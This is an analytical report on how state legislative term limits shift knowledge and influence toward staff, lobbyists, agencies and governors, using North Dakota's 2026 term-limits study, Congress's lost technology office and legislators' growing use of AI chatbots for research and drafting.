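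About 35,000 staff work for the country's 7,382 state legislators, or nearly five for each, according to figures that Niemi and Rulison quote. Large legislatures account for much of that average. North Dakota's Legislative Council, the nonpartisan office that serves the state's 141 legislators, had 48 permanent posts in January 2025, and the legislature expected to hire 87 temporary employees for that year's session, according to *Statement of John Bjornson, Director, North Dakota Legislative Council* (Bjornson, 2025). Even with the temporary employees, that is slightly less than one employee per legislator.

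### Whether staff gained power under term limits

According to Farmer, a political scientist, scholars in the early 1990s expected staff, agencies and lobbyists to hold most of a legislature's institutional memory after experienced members left. New members might rely more on staff for facts and procedure, which is a normal part of staff work. The greater concern was that staff might use that reliance to promote their own views.

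Surveys provide little evidence that either happened. Carey and colleagues saw a possible shift toward staff in 1995, but that was before the first removals, so it could reflect only early adjustments and expectations. After the 2002 survey, they pointed to governors and agencies instead. Wikisum's notes on a draft, which are not fully reliable, list staff among those whose influence hardly changed.

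The journalist Alan Greenblatt, writing in *Governing* magazine in 2006, found little evidence that staff had used turnover to impose their views on inexperienced members. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits*, which summarizes his article, adds that staff often turn over as quickly as legislators do. Many of them would therefore have little more experience than the members.

Staff influence is also hard to detect. An analyst who chooses which three options go into a memo can shape a bill without anyone outside the office knowing. Because lobbyists have to register their clients, a lack of evidence of influence is less reassuring for staff than for lobbyists.

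California is a poor test of the prediction because it lost many of its nonpartisan experts around the time it adopted term limits. The staff who remained may have become more important to individual members even as the staff as a whole became weaker. A state that adopted term limits but kept its staff would be a better test.

Term limits gave staff more teaching to do. Colorado paired each new legislator with a veteran staff member and handed out a notebook explaining the legislature's rules, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006). California ran a ten-day course for new Assembly members, with later sessions on the legislative process. Cain and Kousser found that the course did not help members get more of their bills passed. Colorado's arrangement may work differently, since a new member can go back to the same person when a problem comes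 up later.

Niemi and Rulison report that some members who reach their term limit take staff jobs in the legislature, so some of their experience also stays there. They can no longer vote or chair a committee, but they can still explain to a newcomer why a committee acted as it did.

Program evaluation offices may also help legislatures retain knowledge. They examine whether a program is doing what legislators meant it to do, and members who arrive years later can read their written evaluations. In *The impact of term limits on legislative program evaluation*, Mohan and Stutzman (1999) predicted that rapid turnover could give these offices a larger role as sources of institutional memory and credible information. They wrote before term limits had removed anyone in most of the states that have them. The prediction is plausible for long-running programs such as Medicaid, but few AI laws have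 been in force long enough to evaluate.

### When the staff leave too

Staff can preserve knowledge only if they stay or pass it on. Suppose three analysts work on an AI law, and each independently has a chance q of leaving in any given year, where q is the share of staff who leave each year. The chance that a particular analyst is still there after n years is (1 − q)^n, and the chance that at least one of the three is still there is 1 − [1 − (1 − q)^n]^3.

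| Staff who leave each year | A particular analyst remains after 4 years | After 8 years | At least one of three remains after 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 96% | 82% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 56% | 16% |

A small team is a good safeguard at the lower rate. By then, an eight-year limit would have removed every member who was in the chamber when the law passed, but a new legislator could probably still find someone on the team who had worked on it. At the higher rate, everyone on the team who had worked on the law would probably be gone too.

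North Dakota may be closer to the higher rate. Its Legislative Council, an office of about 45, hired 17 people in 2024. Only three filled posts the state had added that September, so up to 14 replaced people who had left. One year may not be typical. Turnover is also often highest among recent hires, and if that is true here, the long-serving staff who know the most are less likely to leave than the table suggests. Since the 2019 session, the council has raised the pay of key staff each time they complete a session. Even so, its director, Bjornson, told legislators in March 2025 that it had lost some key staff over the past year and that other employers found its people attractive.

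Congress can also lose knowledge when staff leave. A senator may have served for 20 years while the aide who handles AI arrived last spring. *Memo*, from LegBranch, a website about reforming Congress, reports that current staff often name low pay and poor working conditions as the main reasons colleagues left to become lobbyists. The colleagues themselves may have had other reasons. Higher pay would probably keep some staff, but lobbying firms can raise their offers too.

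An aide who leaves to lobby may be happy to share their knowledge with the old office, but they now represent a client's interests. The member also has to rely on a replacement who may know very little about the subject. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says congressional staff come to him because "my boss wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing more.

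The memo also cites term limits for committee chairs as a cause. House Republicans, for example, limit their chairs to six years. Former chairs usually stay in Congress, so their subject knowledge remains, but their successors hire the committee's staff and decide which bills get a hearing.

### North Dakota prepares for its limits

In 2025, before term limits had removed anyone, North Dakota's legislators set aside $225,000 for consultants to study the limits' effects. The study would examine whether members would need more training and staff, whether the legislature would have to meet every year instead of every other year, and whether limits would "unduly impair" its ability to lead on policy. Garty, Oban and Mitchell (2026) delivered the results, *Impact of Term Limits Study Report*, on April 1. Oban is a former state senator.

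The study began with research from other states and interviews with seven legislative leaders. Surveys of legislators and the public followed, along with discussions with residents and with about 40 representatives of associations, many of which employ lobbyists. It reports five expected effects: a loss of institutional knowledge, a shift of influence toward staff and outside groups, more strain on the legislature's capacity, faster turnover of leaders, and difficulty recruiting and supporting new members.

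Garty and colleagues chose these effects before running either survey, then asked legislators about them. The survey therefore does not show whether legislators would have raised the same concerns unprompted. It also cannot independently confirm the earlier research, since the questions came from it.

The forecast of departures is more solid. Garty and colleagues expect the limits to affect 34% of sitting legislators in 2028 and 51% in 2030, or about 48 and 72 people. Members first reach the eight-year limit in 2030, but terms last four years, so those whose seats come up in 2028 presumably could not finish another term within it. An earlier Legislative Council forecast, reported by the radio station KNOX, gave up to 69 members in 2028 and another 72 in 2030, together the entire legislature. The newer figure for 2028 is probably lower because some members have left since the earlier forecast,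 and their successors' eight years started later.

Some of these people could move to the other chamber, as many have in states with older limits. But 55% of the legislators surveyed said they were not at all likely to run for the other chamber on reaching the limit, and only 23% called it likely or definite. If they act as they expect to, North Dakota will keep less legislative experience than its limit of eight years in each chamber allows.

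Of the 141 legislators, 86 (61%) answered the survey. The table combines those who chose "very significant" and "significant" for the first two questions.

| Source of information or influence | Legislators rely on it now | Term limits will increase its influence | It will gain the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists and associations | 84% | 85% | 41% |
| Executive agencies | 76% | 84% | 42% |
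| Legislative Council staff | 90% | 87% | 2% |
| Constituents | 61% | 38% | 10% |

Most legislators expected staff to gain influence, but when asked which group would gain the most, almost none chose staff, and the rest split almost evenly between agencies and lobbyists. About 96% called their colleagues a significant or very significant source for understanding bills, a higher share than for any other source, but term limits will remove many of those colleagues.

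The respondents had a personal stake in the subject, since term limits will end many of their careers, and at least 38% had already served for nine years or more. They also answered a direct question about whether limits would impair the legislature's ability to lead. In the published results, 49% chose "very significant", nobody chose "significant" and 26% chose "unsure". This distribution is odd enough to suggest a printing error, so it is weak evidence on the question legislators most wanted answered.

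The public had far fewer doubts about term limits. In a January 2026 survey of 600 residents, 84% supported legislative term limits at the start of the interview and 80% at the end. In 2022, 63% of voters had approved the measure. Legislators suspected that some supporters thought it limited members of Congress. In the survey, 40% of respondents did believe this, but 59% knew that it applied to state legislators.

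The legislature began adding staff before the study was complete. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Legislative Council Budget No. 160* shows that the legislature approved 25 new posts for 2025–27, raising the total from 45 to 70, and added $4.9 million for their pay. The posts include policy analysts, program evaluators, lawyers and computer specialists. Dubensky (2025) reports in *North Dakota Legislature to Boost Program Oversight With New Hires* that the council planned to hire four policy analysts first and eventually form a division for policy and program evaluation.

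Bjornson said in KVRR's *North Dakota Legislature to boost program oversight with new hires* that even with 70 employees, the council would remain one of the five smallest offices of its kind. Montana, whose legislature also meets every two years, had 143 permanent legislative staff in 2021, and South Dakota had 28. The budget covers only the first 25 new posts. Another 25 are proposed for 2027–29, though Garty and colleagues describe them in one passage as already approved and elsewhere as a proposal.

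More staff will not necessarily mean more knowledge of AI. The first two policy analysts, hired in 2024, specialized in energy and taxes, according to KVRR's *North Dakota adds 3 staff to help legislators*. That was sensible, since legislators had already asked for at least 45 bill drafts on taxes. But a small office has to weigh expertise in AI against expertise in subjects that come up every session. This is part of the appeal of using AI tools for research and drafting.

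Many of the study's recommendations aim to help legislators learn faster. New members now get a brief orientation spread across a three-day December session that also handles official business. North Dakota requires new county commissioners and school board members to complete training within a year of taking office. Nevada spends eight days on orientation for new legislators, in three stages. Garty and colleagues recommend a separate, longer course, a formal mentoring program that could include former legislators, and full-time training staff. They also suggest keeping members on the same committees between sessions so they can continue studying a subject.

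The legislature could meet annually within its existing limit of 80 days every two years, or move its regular session to even-numbered years. The second option would give people elected in November about a year to prepare, instead of a few weeks. Seventy percent of the public supported annual sessions, and 53% of legislators thought they would help members gain experience. In 2025, the House passed a bill for annual sessions, but the Senate rejected it 30 to 17.

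Staff can also know things they are not free to tell members. In North Dakota, the council's lawyers keep bill drafts confidential. If two legislators ask for nearly the same AI bill, staff can offer to put them in touch but cannot make them work together. The study recommends letting legislators see one another's draft requests. Montana makes these requests public.

Garty and colleagues propose an online directory to help legislators find associations, agencies, tribal governments and registered lobbyists. Each organization would write its own entry. The directory would help newcomers who don't know whom to call, and it would list small groups alongside large ones. But it might also increase the influence of outside groups, because it would direct new members toward lobbyists and agencies, the groups that legislators expect to gain the most. Listing groups on both sides of an issue together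 would reduce that risk.

The study records what legislators and others expect, because the limits have not yet forced anyone out. Its survey will be most useful if somebody repeats it after 2030 and asks new members whom they consulted.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

More training and general research staff would help a legislature with procedure, but technical questions about AI need different expertise. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to explain complex technologies and their likely effects. The office produced some 750 reports over its 23 years, according to Transformer.

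The process began when the head of a congressional committee asked for a report. Some requests needed only a quick answer informed by science, while others led to detailed studies costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to give its approval. The requesting committee then received the full report, and every member of Congress could get a summary.

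This arrangement gave both parties some reason to trust the results, because neither controlled the board. Because committees requested the work, it was also likely to concern decisions that Congress faced. But an ordinary member with a good question first had to interest a committee leader in it.

Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. A commentator at the time called the closure "Death by Congressional Ignorance". The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, which is less than twice what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The saving was small relative to the federal budget, though supporters of smaller government could reply that the same is true of most individual programs.

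### What Congress has instead

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, created a science and technology team in 2019 to take on the mission of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the publication Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace the OTA. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background reports for them, including on AI.

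In 2018 Kosar and Zach Graves, now Hammond's colleague at FAI, proposed rebuilding a version of the OTA. Congress could also expand the GAO team, pay for more committee staff, or create an office of experts in regulation and cost-benefit analysis. Graves thinks a modern equivalent of the OTA would cost about $100 million a year, more than twice the OTA's old budget adjusted for inflation. He also thinks it would have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s.

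$100 million divided among the 535 voting members of Congress is about $187,000 each, which would probably pay for one experienced specialist in every office. The specialist would know the member's aims and be available at short notice, but would have to cover all of technology alone and might leave after two years. A central office could employ people who each know one part of the field well, and their reports would remain when they left. Congress would get more technical depth from the central office, as long as members read its reports.

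Neither arrangement would attract many leading AI researchers, since AI companies can pay far more. Kosar accepts this, but argues that people who know much more than the average legislator would still improve debate. They could tell legislators what a company's briefing had left out, which requires less expertise than building a frontier model.

Congress sets the budgets of its own support agencies, so it could act on any of these proposals. Kosar thinks it hasn't because voters assume Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians want to argue otherwise. North Dakota's legislators increased their nonpartisan staff by more than half in one budget, but they could cite term limits as the reason.

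Germany kept its parliamentary technology assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. This made Germany one of the first countries to have such a study. A permanent office can respond quickly because it doesn't have to recruit people or agree on procedures first. The study's early publication does not show that German legislators used it or wrote better laws as a result.

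Kosar points out that in a parliamentary system, civil servants in the executive branch develop more of the policy, while Congress has to write more of its laws itself. On that view, the United States needs a technology assessment office more than Germany does, but only Germany has kept its office.

### Fellowships and training

Fellowships supply some of the technical knowledge that Congress does not pay for. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. Other programs teach people who already work there. FAI runs a conservative fellowship on AI policy for mid-career staff, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff. FAI also helps sponsor a network that offers more senior policymakers dinners, sessions with experts, and trips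 to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

A placement lets an expert take part when a congressional office decides what to do about a bill. Training reaches more people, and its effects may last longer because the staff already know how Congress works and have jobs to return to. A few days of training can teach generalists which claims to question, though it cannot make them engineers.

Critics object that too many fellowships have links to the technology industry. Even if funders give fellows no orders, a program can choose applicants who already see AI as its funders do, and those fellows then influence which experts a member meets and which risks the member takes seriously. This influence may also be harder to notice than a lobbyist's. A legislator can allow for a lobbyist's bias because the client is public, but may see a fellow as a neutral colleague.

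Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are good on balance, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. Without them, many offices would depend more on briefings from the companies themselves, whose interests are at least as strong as the funders'. A fellow also works under the member's direction and can hear opposing views. These are good reasons to have fellows, but they do not remove the problem of selection. Offices could reduce that problem by asking who pays for each fellow and taking fellows from programs with different funders.

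Kosar also asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Permanent employees would owe nothing to an outside funder and could stay longer than fellows. Until Congress creates those jobs, a fellow who wants to stay has to find an opening in an office or committee, and may well get a better offer from a company first.

Horizon, TechCongress and the Stanford boot camp all concentrate on the federal government, so state legislators have to find this kind of help elsewhere. State legislators write most of the country's AI laws, often with far fewer staff than Congress.

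## What passes to governors and agencies

State legislators who cannot settle a technical question can delegate it to an agency by passing a statute that authorizes the agency to set the details by rule, usually after inviting public comment. Turnover could strengthen the executive branch if new legislators delegate details they do not know how to write. It could also do so later, if nobody left in the legislature can judge an agency's account of its own work.

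### When legislators write the details themselves

Some statutes give an agency detailed instructions, while others set little more than a goal. *Limiting More Than Terms?* (Hardwick, 2024) summarizes an influential 2002 explanation by John Huber and Charles Shipan, in which an agency's discretion depends on conflict over policy, legislative capacity, and who else can constrain the agency. Legislators who distrust an agency have a reason to write detailed instructions, but they need the time and knowledge to do it. They have less reason if courts or later oversight will constrain the agency.

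The earlier example of a testing rule for AI systems can show what this implies for an inexperienced chamber. The rule's strictness runs from 0 to 1, and a legislator's loss is the square of the error. Suppose she lets an agency set the figure. The agency knows the right answer but wants the rule to differ from it by d, and later oversight prevents a share m of that drift. If she writes the rule herself, her error depends on how narrow a range w she can place the right answer in. She does better by delegating when

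[d(1 − m)]² < w²/12, or d < w / [√12 × (1 − m)]

A newcomer who knows nothing about testing has a w of 1. The table assumes that a veteran can narrow the answer to a range of 0.4.

| Legislator | Share of drift that oversight prevents | Largest disagreement at which she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran who will stay to watch the agency | half | 0.23 |
| Veteran who is about to leave | none | 0.12 |
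| Newcomer in a chamber that watches the agency | half | 0.58 |
| Newcomer in a chamber that does not | none | 0.29 |

Term limits leave legislators with less knowledge and shorter careers. Knowing less makes them more willing to delegate, because an agency with somewhat different aims will still make smaller mistakes than they would, but a short career makes them less willing, because they will not be there to correct the agency. In the example these effects nearly cancel out, since replacing the first legislator in the table with the last raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.29. A legislature with good staff might lose its long careers but keep most of its knowledge, in which case term limits should lead it to delegate less.

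The legislator also does better if she lets an agency with a small bias decide than if she only takes its advice. At a bias of 0.1, her expected squared error is 0.01 if the agency sets the figure without oversight and 0.031 if it only advises her. When the agency decides, however, every error goes in the agency's direction.

### Whether term limits lead to looser laws

The most direct test found that legislators under term limits leave agencies less discretion. *Term-limited legislators use lawmaking to keep a closer hold on policy implementation* (Vakilifathi, 2017) examined state laws on how officials approve, renew and close charter schools, which are public schools with more freedom than ordinary ones. The study used software to sort more than 6,500 sentences from 42 states, covering 1991 to 2013, into those that required an action and those that allowed one. After a state adopted term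 limits, its legislature added 21% more mandatory words. A one percent rise in the share of members in their final term was associated with a further 0.94% increase in mandatory words.

Vakilifathi's explanation is that legislators with short careers cannot supervise an agency for long, so they write their wishes into the statute before they leave. The abstract of the journal version, *Constraining Bureaucrats Today Knowing You'll Be Gone Tomorrow*, describes this as a control that legislators impose in advance instead of checking on the agency afterward.

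Counting mandatory words is a reasonable way to compare thousands of sentences, but a law with more of them doesn't necessarily give an agency less discretion. Requiring that an agency "shall consider all relevant risks" adds mandatory words and still lets the agency decide which risks are relevant. Many of the words in these laws also bind local school boards, which often approve charter schools, so those words may do little to restrain a governor. And by 2013 legislators could borrow from two decades of charter school laws in other states. A chamber writing its first rules for AI agents would have much less to copy, so its members' lack of knowledge might matter more than their short careers.

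Other research suggests the opposite. The six-state comparison of laws before and after term limits found that laws became simpler in the three less professional legislatures and more intricate in California. A simpler law often leaves more for an agency to fill in, though it may just cover a simpler subject. Hardwick cites Boushey and McGrath, who found that administrators had more influence over policy in states that paid legislators less, and Kroeger, who found that more bills originate as agency requests where term limits or scarce resources constrain the legislature. An agency that drafts its own bill can write broad discretion for itself into the text, and a count of mandatory words would not necessarily reveal it.

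The results are consistent if staff and pay largely determine which effect is stronger. Nobody seems to have tested that directly by comparing how term limits changed delegation on the same subject in well-staffed and poorly staffed legislatures.

### Governors

Carey and colleagues reported that legislators' answers to the 2002 national survey suggested term limits had strengthened both governors and agencies. Powell adds that these gains came mainly after limits began removing members, not when states adopted them. She infers that governors and agencies gained because veterans left, rather than because everyone's incentives had changed. States with strong governors may have been more likely to adopt limits, but the delay suggests this isn't the whole explanation. If it were, governors should have looked just as strong in states where limits had not yet removed anyone. The states where limits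 took effect early may still differ from the rest in other ways.

The survey measured legislators' opinions, which people inside agencies may not share. Vakilifathi mentions research in which heads of state agencies rated legislators under term limits as more influential in lawmaking than legislators elsewhere. This may be because legislators notice the power they have lost, while agency heads notice the unusually detailed instructions they receive.

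Budgets provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's impressions. Cain and Kousser compared the amounts California's governors proposed for each budget item in three areas with the amounts the state finally approved. They chose two budgets from before term limits and two from after, pairing each earlier budget with a later one proposed by a governor of the same party under similar economic conditions.

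| Share of spending changed from the governor's proposal | Before limits: 1980–81 (Democrat) | After limits: 2000–01 (Democrat) | Before limits: 1987–88 (Republican) | After limits: 1997–98 (Republican) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 3.7% |
| Higher education | 7.7% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| All three | 19.5% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 6.8% |

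Cain and Kousser conclude that legislators changed about half as much of the budget after term limits as before. The totals support this, but the entire fall comes from health care. Without health care, the share that changed rose slightly in both comparisons, from 7.7% to 8.2% and from 9.2% to 10.0%. The legislature's handling of health spending plainly changed, and lost expertise is a fair guess at the cause, since health programs are among the most complicated in a state budget. But four budgets are too few to rule out causes particular to health care, and they do not show a decline across the rest of the budget.

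Kousser made a similar comparison of other states and found that legislative changes to the governor's budget also fell in Colorado, Maine and Oregon, which had term limits, but rose in Illinois and New Mexico, which did not. This makes an explanation specific to California less likely.

Butcher found a much smaller effect in 17 states, 12 of them with term limits, between 2008 and 2018. Final appropriations rarely differed from the governor's proposal by more than 10%, and neither appropriations nor vetoes differed noticeably between states with and without limits. Governors got their way slightly more often in states with limits, but the formal rules of budgeting mattered more. Florida's governor, for instance, can veto spending however experienced the legislators are. Governor Rick Scott vetoed over $11 billion of the 2017 budget, most of it for schools, because he wanted the legislature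 to spend more on them.

The studies may disagree partly because they looked at budgets in different levels of detail. A pilot for Cain and Kousser's study compared only the totals for broad program areas and found no clear effect of term limits. Legislators can move a lot of money between items without changing a total by much. Butcher also studied budgets from much later, when legislatures had had years to adapt. Oklahoma, for example, set up an office in 2019 to gather budget data and investigate spending for its legislators.

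Butcher also interviewed legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio and Oklahoma, all of which have term limits. Of the 97 who said how much they relied on the governor's office for information, 60 answered "none" or "little" and seven answered "a lot". Newer members relied on it no more than experienced ones. Republicans relied on it more than Democrats did, and all four governors were Republicans. If governors have gained from turnover, it is probably not because they became new members' main source of information.

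Butcher lists several works that link weaker oversight to more deference to the executive, including a 2013 article by Baker and Hedge on open conflict between the branches. Conflict is hard to interpret, though, because a legislature that rarely fights the governor may be deferring to him or may agree with him.

### Checking what agencies do

Voters give legislators little credit for supervising agencies, so many legislators neglected it long before term limits. They often wait for a complaint before acting, a practice political scientists call fire alarm oversight. The argument that term limits made the neglect worse relies largely on interviews and on records from California and Michigan.

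California's legislature attaches requests to each year's budget asking agencies for information. Cain and Kousser counted an average of 199 requests a year from 1985 to 1990. The average fell to 119 in the six reports after voters adopted term limits, and was 121 from 1996 to 2002. The limits did not remove anyone until 1996, and the average hardly changed once newcomers replaced the veterans, so inexperience cannot explain the drop. Cain and Kousser think members who knew their careers would be short lost interest in unglamorous work. The cuts to expert staff that came with the limits explain the drop at least as well.

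Audits followed a different pattern, declining and then recovering. The legislature received about 46 audit reports a year from 1980 to 1990, 34 from 1991 to 1996, and 43 from 1997 to 2001, after most veterans had left. New members evidently learned to use audits. The later audits covered fewer departments, and fewer arrived in time for the next budget, though the change in timing could be due to chance.

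New members could also run a serious investigation. In November 1999, a San Fernando Valley resident called a state senate committee to ask who was paying for public service announcements featuring the insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush. Committee staff traced the money to a nonprofit foundation that had received $11 million from insurers. His department had largely disregarded its staff's advice to fine those insurers over their handling of claims from the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Quackenbush resigned in July 2000, after hearings in both chambers.

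Cain and Kousser credit much of this to people whom term limits would soon remove, including a senator who had spent ten years in the Assembly. But the Assembly also hired expertise it lacked, in the form of a lawyer who had handled white-collar crime cases for federal prosecutors. The speaker who paid for the lawyer also created an office of oversight, which faded after he reached his own term limit in 2002. So a legislature can hire the knowledge it needs for one inquiry, but somebody has to want the inquiry, and the arrangement may end when that person leaves.

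In Michigan, Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues found that fewer legislators saw overseeing agencies as part of their job after term limits. Many did not understand what monitoring involved until their last term. Niemi and Rulison concluded from such research that term limits have reduced oversight, largely because of inexperience.

Butcher's interviews cast some doubt on the idea that inexperience explains weak oversight. Of 91 legislators, 56 said they spent little or no time monitoring agencies, and only ten said "a lot" or "most". Many wished they could do more, though one in Oklahoma said it was not his job. After adjusting for differences between the states, Butcher found no statistically significant relationship between legislators' years of service and how much they monitored agencies. She concludes that legislators, whatever their experience, neglect oversight because it does not help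 them win elections.

That conclusion is stronger than her numbers support. The model estimates how each extra year of service changes the odds of a higher answer on a three-step scale. For monitoring, the coefficient was 0.071 with a standard error of 0.056. At that estimate, eight more years would raise the odds by about three-quarters, since e^(8 × 0.071) is 1.76. But with only 82 answers, the true effect could be larger or slightly negative, so the interviews do not show whether experience matters for monitoring.

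Agencies may be able to avoid legislative oversight by waiting for legislators to leave office. A California senator told researchers that agencies stall "because they know we won't be around". About 17 years later, a Missouri representative told Butcher much the same thing.

### Whether legislators turn to agencies for information

Butcher found a clearer link with experience when she asked members how much they relied on agency workers in making decisions. Of 96 legislators, 73 said "some" or more, but those who had served longer tended to report less reliance. The coefficient was −0.048 per year of service, with a standard error of 0.023, so eight more years would cut the odds of reporting greater reliance by about a third. She estimates that after six to eight years, when many are about to leave, members rely on agencies only a little.

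Members said they asked agency workers because those workers know how a program runs and what a bill would do to it. Many members, though, thought agencies pushed their own interests. Oklahoma legislators described their approach as "trust but verify", and new members are short of the knowledge they need to verify what agencies tell them.

Butcher interviewed people only in states with term limits, so she could compare newer members with longer-serving ones but couldn't compare those states with states without limits. Hardwick made that comparison by surveying state agency heads. In 2016 she wrote to 793 of them in education, economic development, environment and energy, and social services, and received 110 usable replies, 40 of them from states with term limits.

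Agency heads in states with and without term limits had about as much general contact with legislators, once she adjusted for the size and type of agency and other differences. Agency heads in states with limits asked legislators for information less often, as she had predicted. Legislators in those states also asked agency heads for information less often, although she had predicted the opposite. The odds that an agency head reported more frequent requests from legislators were about a third as large in states with limits (coefficient −1.13, standard error 0.52). The chance that an agency head received such requests at least weekly was 12% without term limits and 5% with them.

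This does not necessarily contradict Butcher. Hardwick measured how often legislators asked, while Butcher measured how much they relied on the answers, and a new member might rely heavily on a single conversation. New members may also call a program manager or the agency's legislative liaison instead of its head, whom a veteran would know personally. Or they may not yet know what to ask, which is the only one of these explanations that would leave an agency's knowledge unused.

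Hardwick's sample is also small. Only 14% of the agency heads gave usable answers, seven states are missing, and 91 people answered the question about legislators seeking information. The true difference could be slight. Still, her result is a good reason to doubt the common assumption that a legislature that lacks knowledge will automatically get it from the bureaucracy.

### California's rules on automated decisions

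An AI rule can depend heavily on a term that the original law did not define. Proposition 24, which California voters approved in November 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency. It required the agency to write rules giving people rights to learn about, and opt out of, businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology", but did not define that term. The rules were due in July 2022, but the agency did not begin formal rulemaking on them until November 2024. It completed them in September 2025, more than three years late, and gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

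The agency's first formal draft covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them. It would have applied to an employer whose managers relied mainly on a software score to choose whom to interview. Business groups objected to the draft's breadth and cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom and a group of legislators also pressed the agency to narrow the rules. Unions and privacy groups urged the agency to keep the rules strong.

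The final rules cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They no longer apply to the employer if a manager understands the score, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. The agency also dropped its proposal to let people opt out of certain kinds of targeted advertising under these rules.

The change from "facilitates" to "replaces" probably affected more businesses than most other parts of the text. To judge it, a legislator would need to know how companies use scores and how often managers overrule them when they are free to. The legislators who cared about the change had to write to the agency like any other commenter, though they could still have passed a bill.

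Voters made this delegation, so it is not evidence of whether term limits make delegation more common. It does show that delegating to an agency differs somewhat from delegating to the governor, who appoints only two of the agency's five board members. The attorney general and legislative leaders appoint the others. Newsom got much of what he wanted, but businesses had asked for the same changes, so the outcome does not show whose objections mattered most.

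### When the agency lacks the knowledge too

The case for delegation depends on agencies knowing things that legislators don't. For long-running programs, they usually do. The agency heads in Hardwick's survey had worked for their states for 17 years on average, about twice as long as many term limits allow a legislator to serve in a chamber. But most of those careers began well before the current generation of AI systems. Someone who has run a state's unemployment office for 20 years knows how claims go wrong but may not know how to test a model that screens them.

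In the testing example, suppose the agency can only place the right answer in a range of width v. With no oversight, the legislator's expected loss from delegating becomes

d² + v²/12

With a bias of 0.1 and a range of 0.4, delegating produces a loss of 0.023. A newcomer would lose 0.083 by writing the rule herself, so she should still delegate. The veteran would lose only 0.013 and should write the rule herself, because the agency knows no more than she does and wants something different. If the agency knows nothing about testing either, the loss from delegating is 0.093, and even the newcomer does better writing the rule herself, because delegating adds the agency's bias without adding any knowledge. Hardwick cites research with a similar implication, which found that agencies with little expertise are less able to carry out what elected officials want.

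An agency can improve its knowledge before it acts. It can hire specialists, though it has to compete for them with the same companies that outbid legislatures. It also has more time than a legislature in a three-month session, and it can publish a draft and wait for corrections. But many of the people who know enough to comment in detail work for the companies the rule would cover. An agency without its own specialists would have to guess how far to discount their comments, as a new legislator does with a lobbyist's claims.

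## Legislators' use of AI systems for research and drafting

A new legislator who doubts what a lobbyist or an agency has told her can now also ask an AI system. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions on almost any subject within seconds and cost far less than an analyst. They should be most useful to members who lack both experience and staff. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that Amber Hulse, a Republican in South Dakota's senate, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and bills. But veterans use it too. Hult's *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (2026) reports that Al Novstrup, who has spent 24 years in the same legislature, uses Gemini and other tools to build arguments for and against bills.

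### How many legislators and staff use AI

The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 20% of legislative staff used AI in 2024 and 44% in 2025. McNally reports these figures in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures modernize. The conference's Will Clark thinks the real share is higher because some staff will not admit to using AI.

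There is less evidence about legislators themselves. *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (Axios, 2026) reports that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 used AI in their legislative work. Ohio has 132 legislators, and those who use AI may have been more likely to respond. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress and the executive branch, in which 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier.

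Spending records give a lower bound on AI use in House offices. Quartz (2026) reports that 44 Democratic and 27 Republican House offices bought ChatGPT. That count excludes free accounts and Microsoft's Copilot. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and about half are in use.

### From summaries to bill drafts

Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House, uses AI to condense long bills into a few sentences on the problem and the proposed remedy, which she shows to colleagues whose support she wants. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff of their own. In Kansas, the House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026, which would have allowed less than eleven minutes per bill even if each day had lasted ten hours. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Kansas Democrat who insists on reading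 testimony herself, thinks many colleagues use chatbots because that pace leaves them no choice, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). She also points out that the legislature already employs people to write summaries.

AI can also speed up comparisons with other states' laws. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas Republican, pastes language from a bill into an AI system and asks which states have already enacted it. He has backed several AI measures, including a 2025 law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. His 2026 bill to set up an AI task force stalled because legislators needed more time to decide who would sit on it.

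Carl Perry had drafted a bill to make it a crime not to alert the authorities when someone threatens suicide. His colleague Hulse, a lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to do so. She used AI summaries to find where to look in each state's code, and Perry used her research to amend his bill. The bill still failed because of what Hulse called "policy concerns".

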